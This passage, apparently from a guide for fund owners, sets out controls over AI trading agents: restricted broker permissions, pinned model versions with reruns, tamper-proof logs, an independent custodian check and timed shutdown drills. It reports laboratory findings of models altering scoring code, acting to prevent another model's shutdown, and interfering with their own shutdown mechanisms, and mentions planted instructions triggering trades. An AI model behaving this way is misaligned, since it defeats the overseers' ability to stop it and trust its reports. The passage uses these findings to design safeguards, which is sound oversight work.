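The owner should first ask what permissions the agent holds at the broker and in the data systems, because its job title on a chart says little about its authority. An agent called "Atlas" might only draft ideas, but if its account can also send orders, a mistake or a planted instruction could turn a draft into a trade. The manager should name the person who can widen those permissions, and the agent should have no way to widen them itself.

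The mandate can require the manager to use a fixed version of the model, give notice before changing it, and rerun past decisions with the new version. If an update causes a breach in 2% of decisions, 50 independent reruns have a 64% chance of revealing at least one, and about 150 are needed for a 95% chance. The manager should also explain what happens when the provider retires the old version. The safe policy is to pause trading until the replacement has passed the reruns.

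Nobody can work out what went wrong without adequate records. The manager should save the model's outputs as well as its inputs, since a rerun may produce a different answer, and should keep the logs where the agent can't edit them. In the overnight case, the parties would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Model version for every call | Whether the miscount began with the update |
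| Holdings sent to the model | Whether the European fund was missing from the data or only from the model's count |
| Change notices from provider and vendor | Who knew about the update, and when |
| Results of every limit check | Whether any code tested the 50% cap, and with which figures |
| Times of orders and trades | How much the agent bought after passing the cap |
| Alerts and replies | Whether anyone had a chance to intervene |

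The second record could determine who pays. If the manager's own data left out the European fund, the manager has no claim against the vendor for the miscount, even though the vendor failed to pass on the notice.

The owner also needs a check that doesn't depend on the manager's agents. In Calvello's example, "Sentinel" watches the portfolio that "Atlas" helps to build, and both might run on the same model. He cites laboratory tests in which models altered scoring code to improve their results, and others in which they acted to prevent another model's shutdown. Those tests weren't about trading and don't show how often such behaviour would occur in an investment firm. The custodian, the bank that holds the fund's assets, can still provide a simple safeguard by calculating the percentage in shares from its own records each morning and sending it directly to the trustees.

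Finally, the manager should demonstrate the stop to the owner with the agent running on a test account, and the owner should measure the time from the decision to stop until no further order can go out. Calvello cites a study of more than 100,000 trials in which some leading models interfered with their shutdown mechanism to complete their work. In certain settings this happened in up to 97% of trials, which is another reason to put the stop at the broker.

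In the overnight example, if a stop that took ten minutes to complete had begun when the portfolio passed 50%, about £300,000 of further purchases would have gone through instead of £4 million. Starting it then would have required an alert and someone awake to receive it. The owner should therefore ask for one drill outside office hours, without warning the person on duty.
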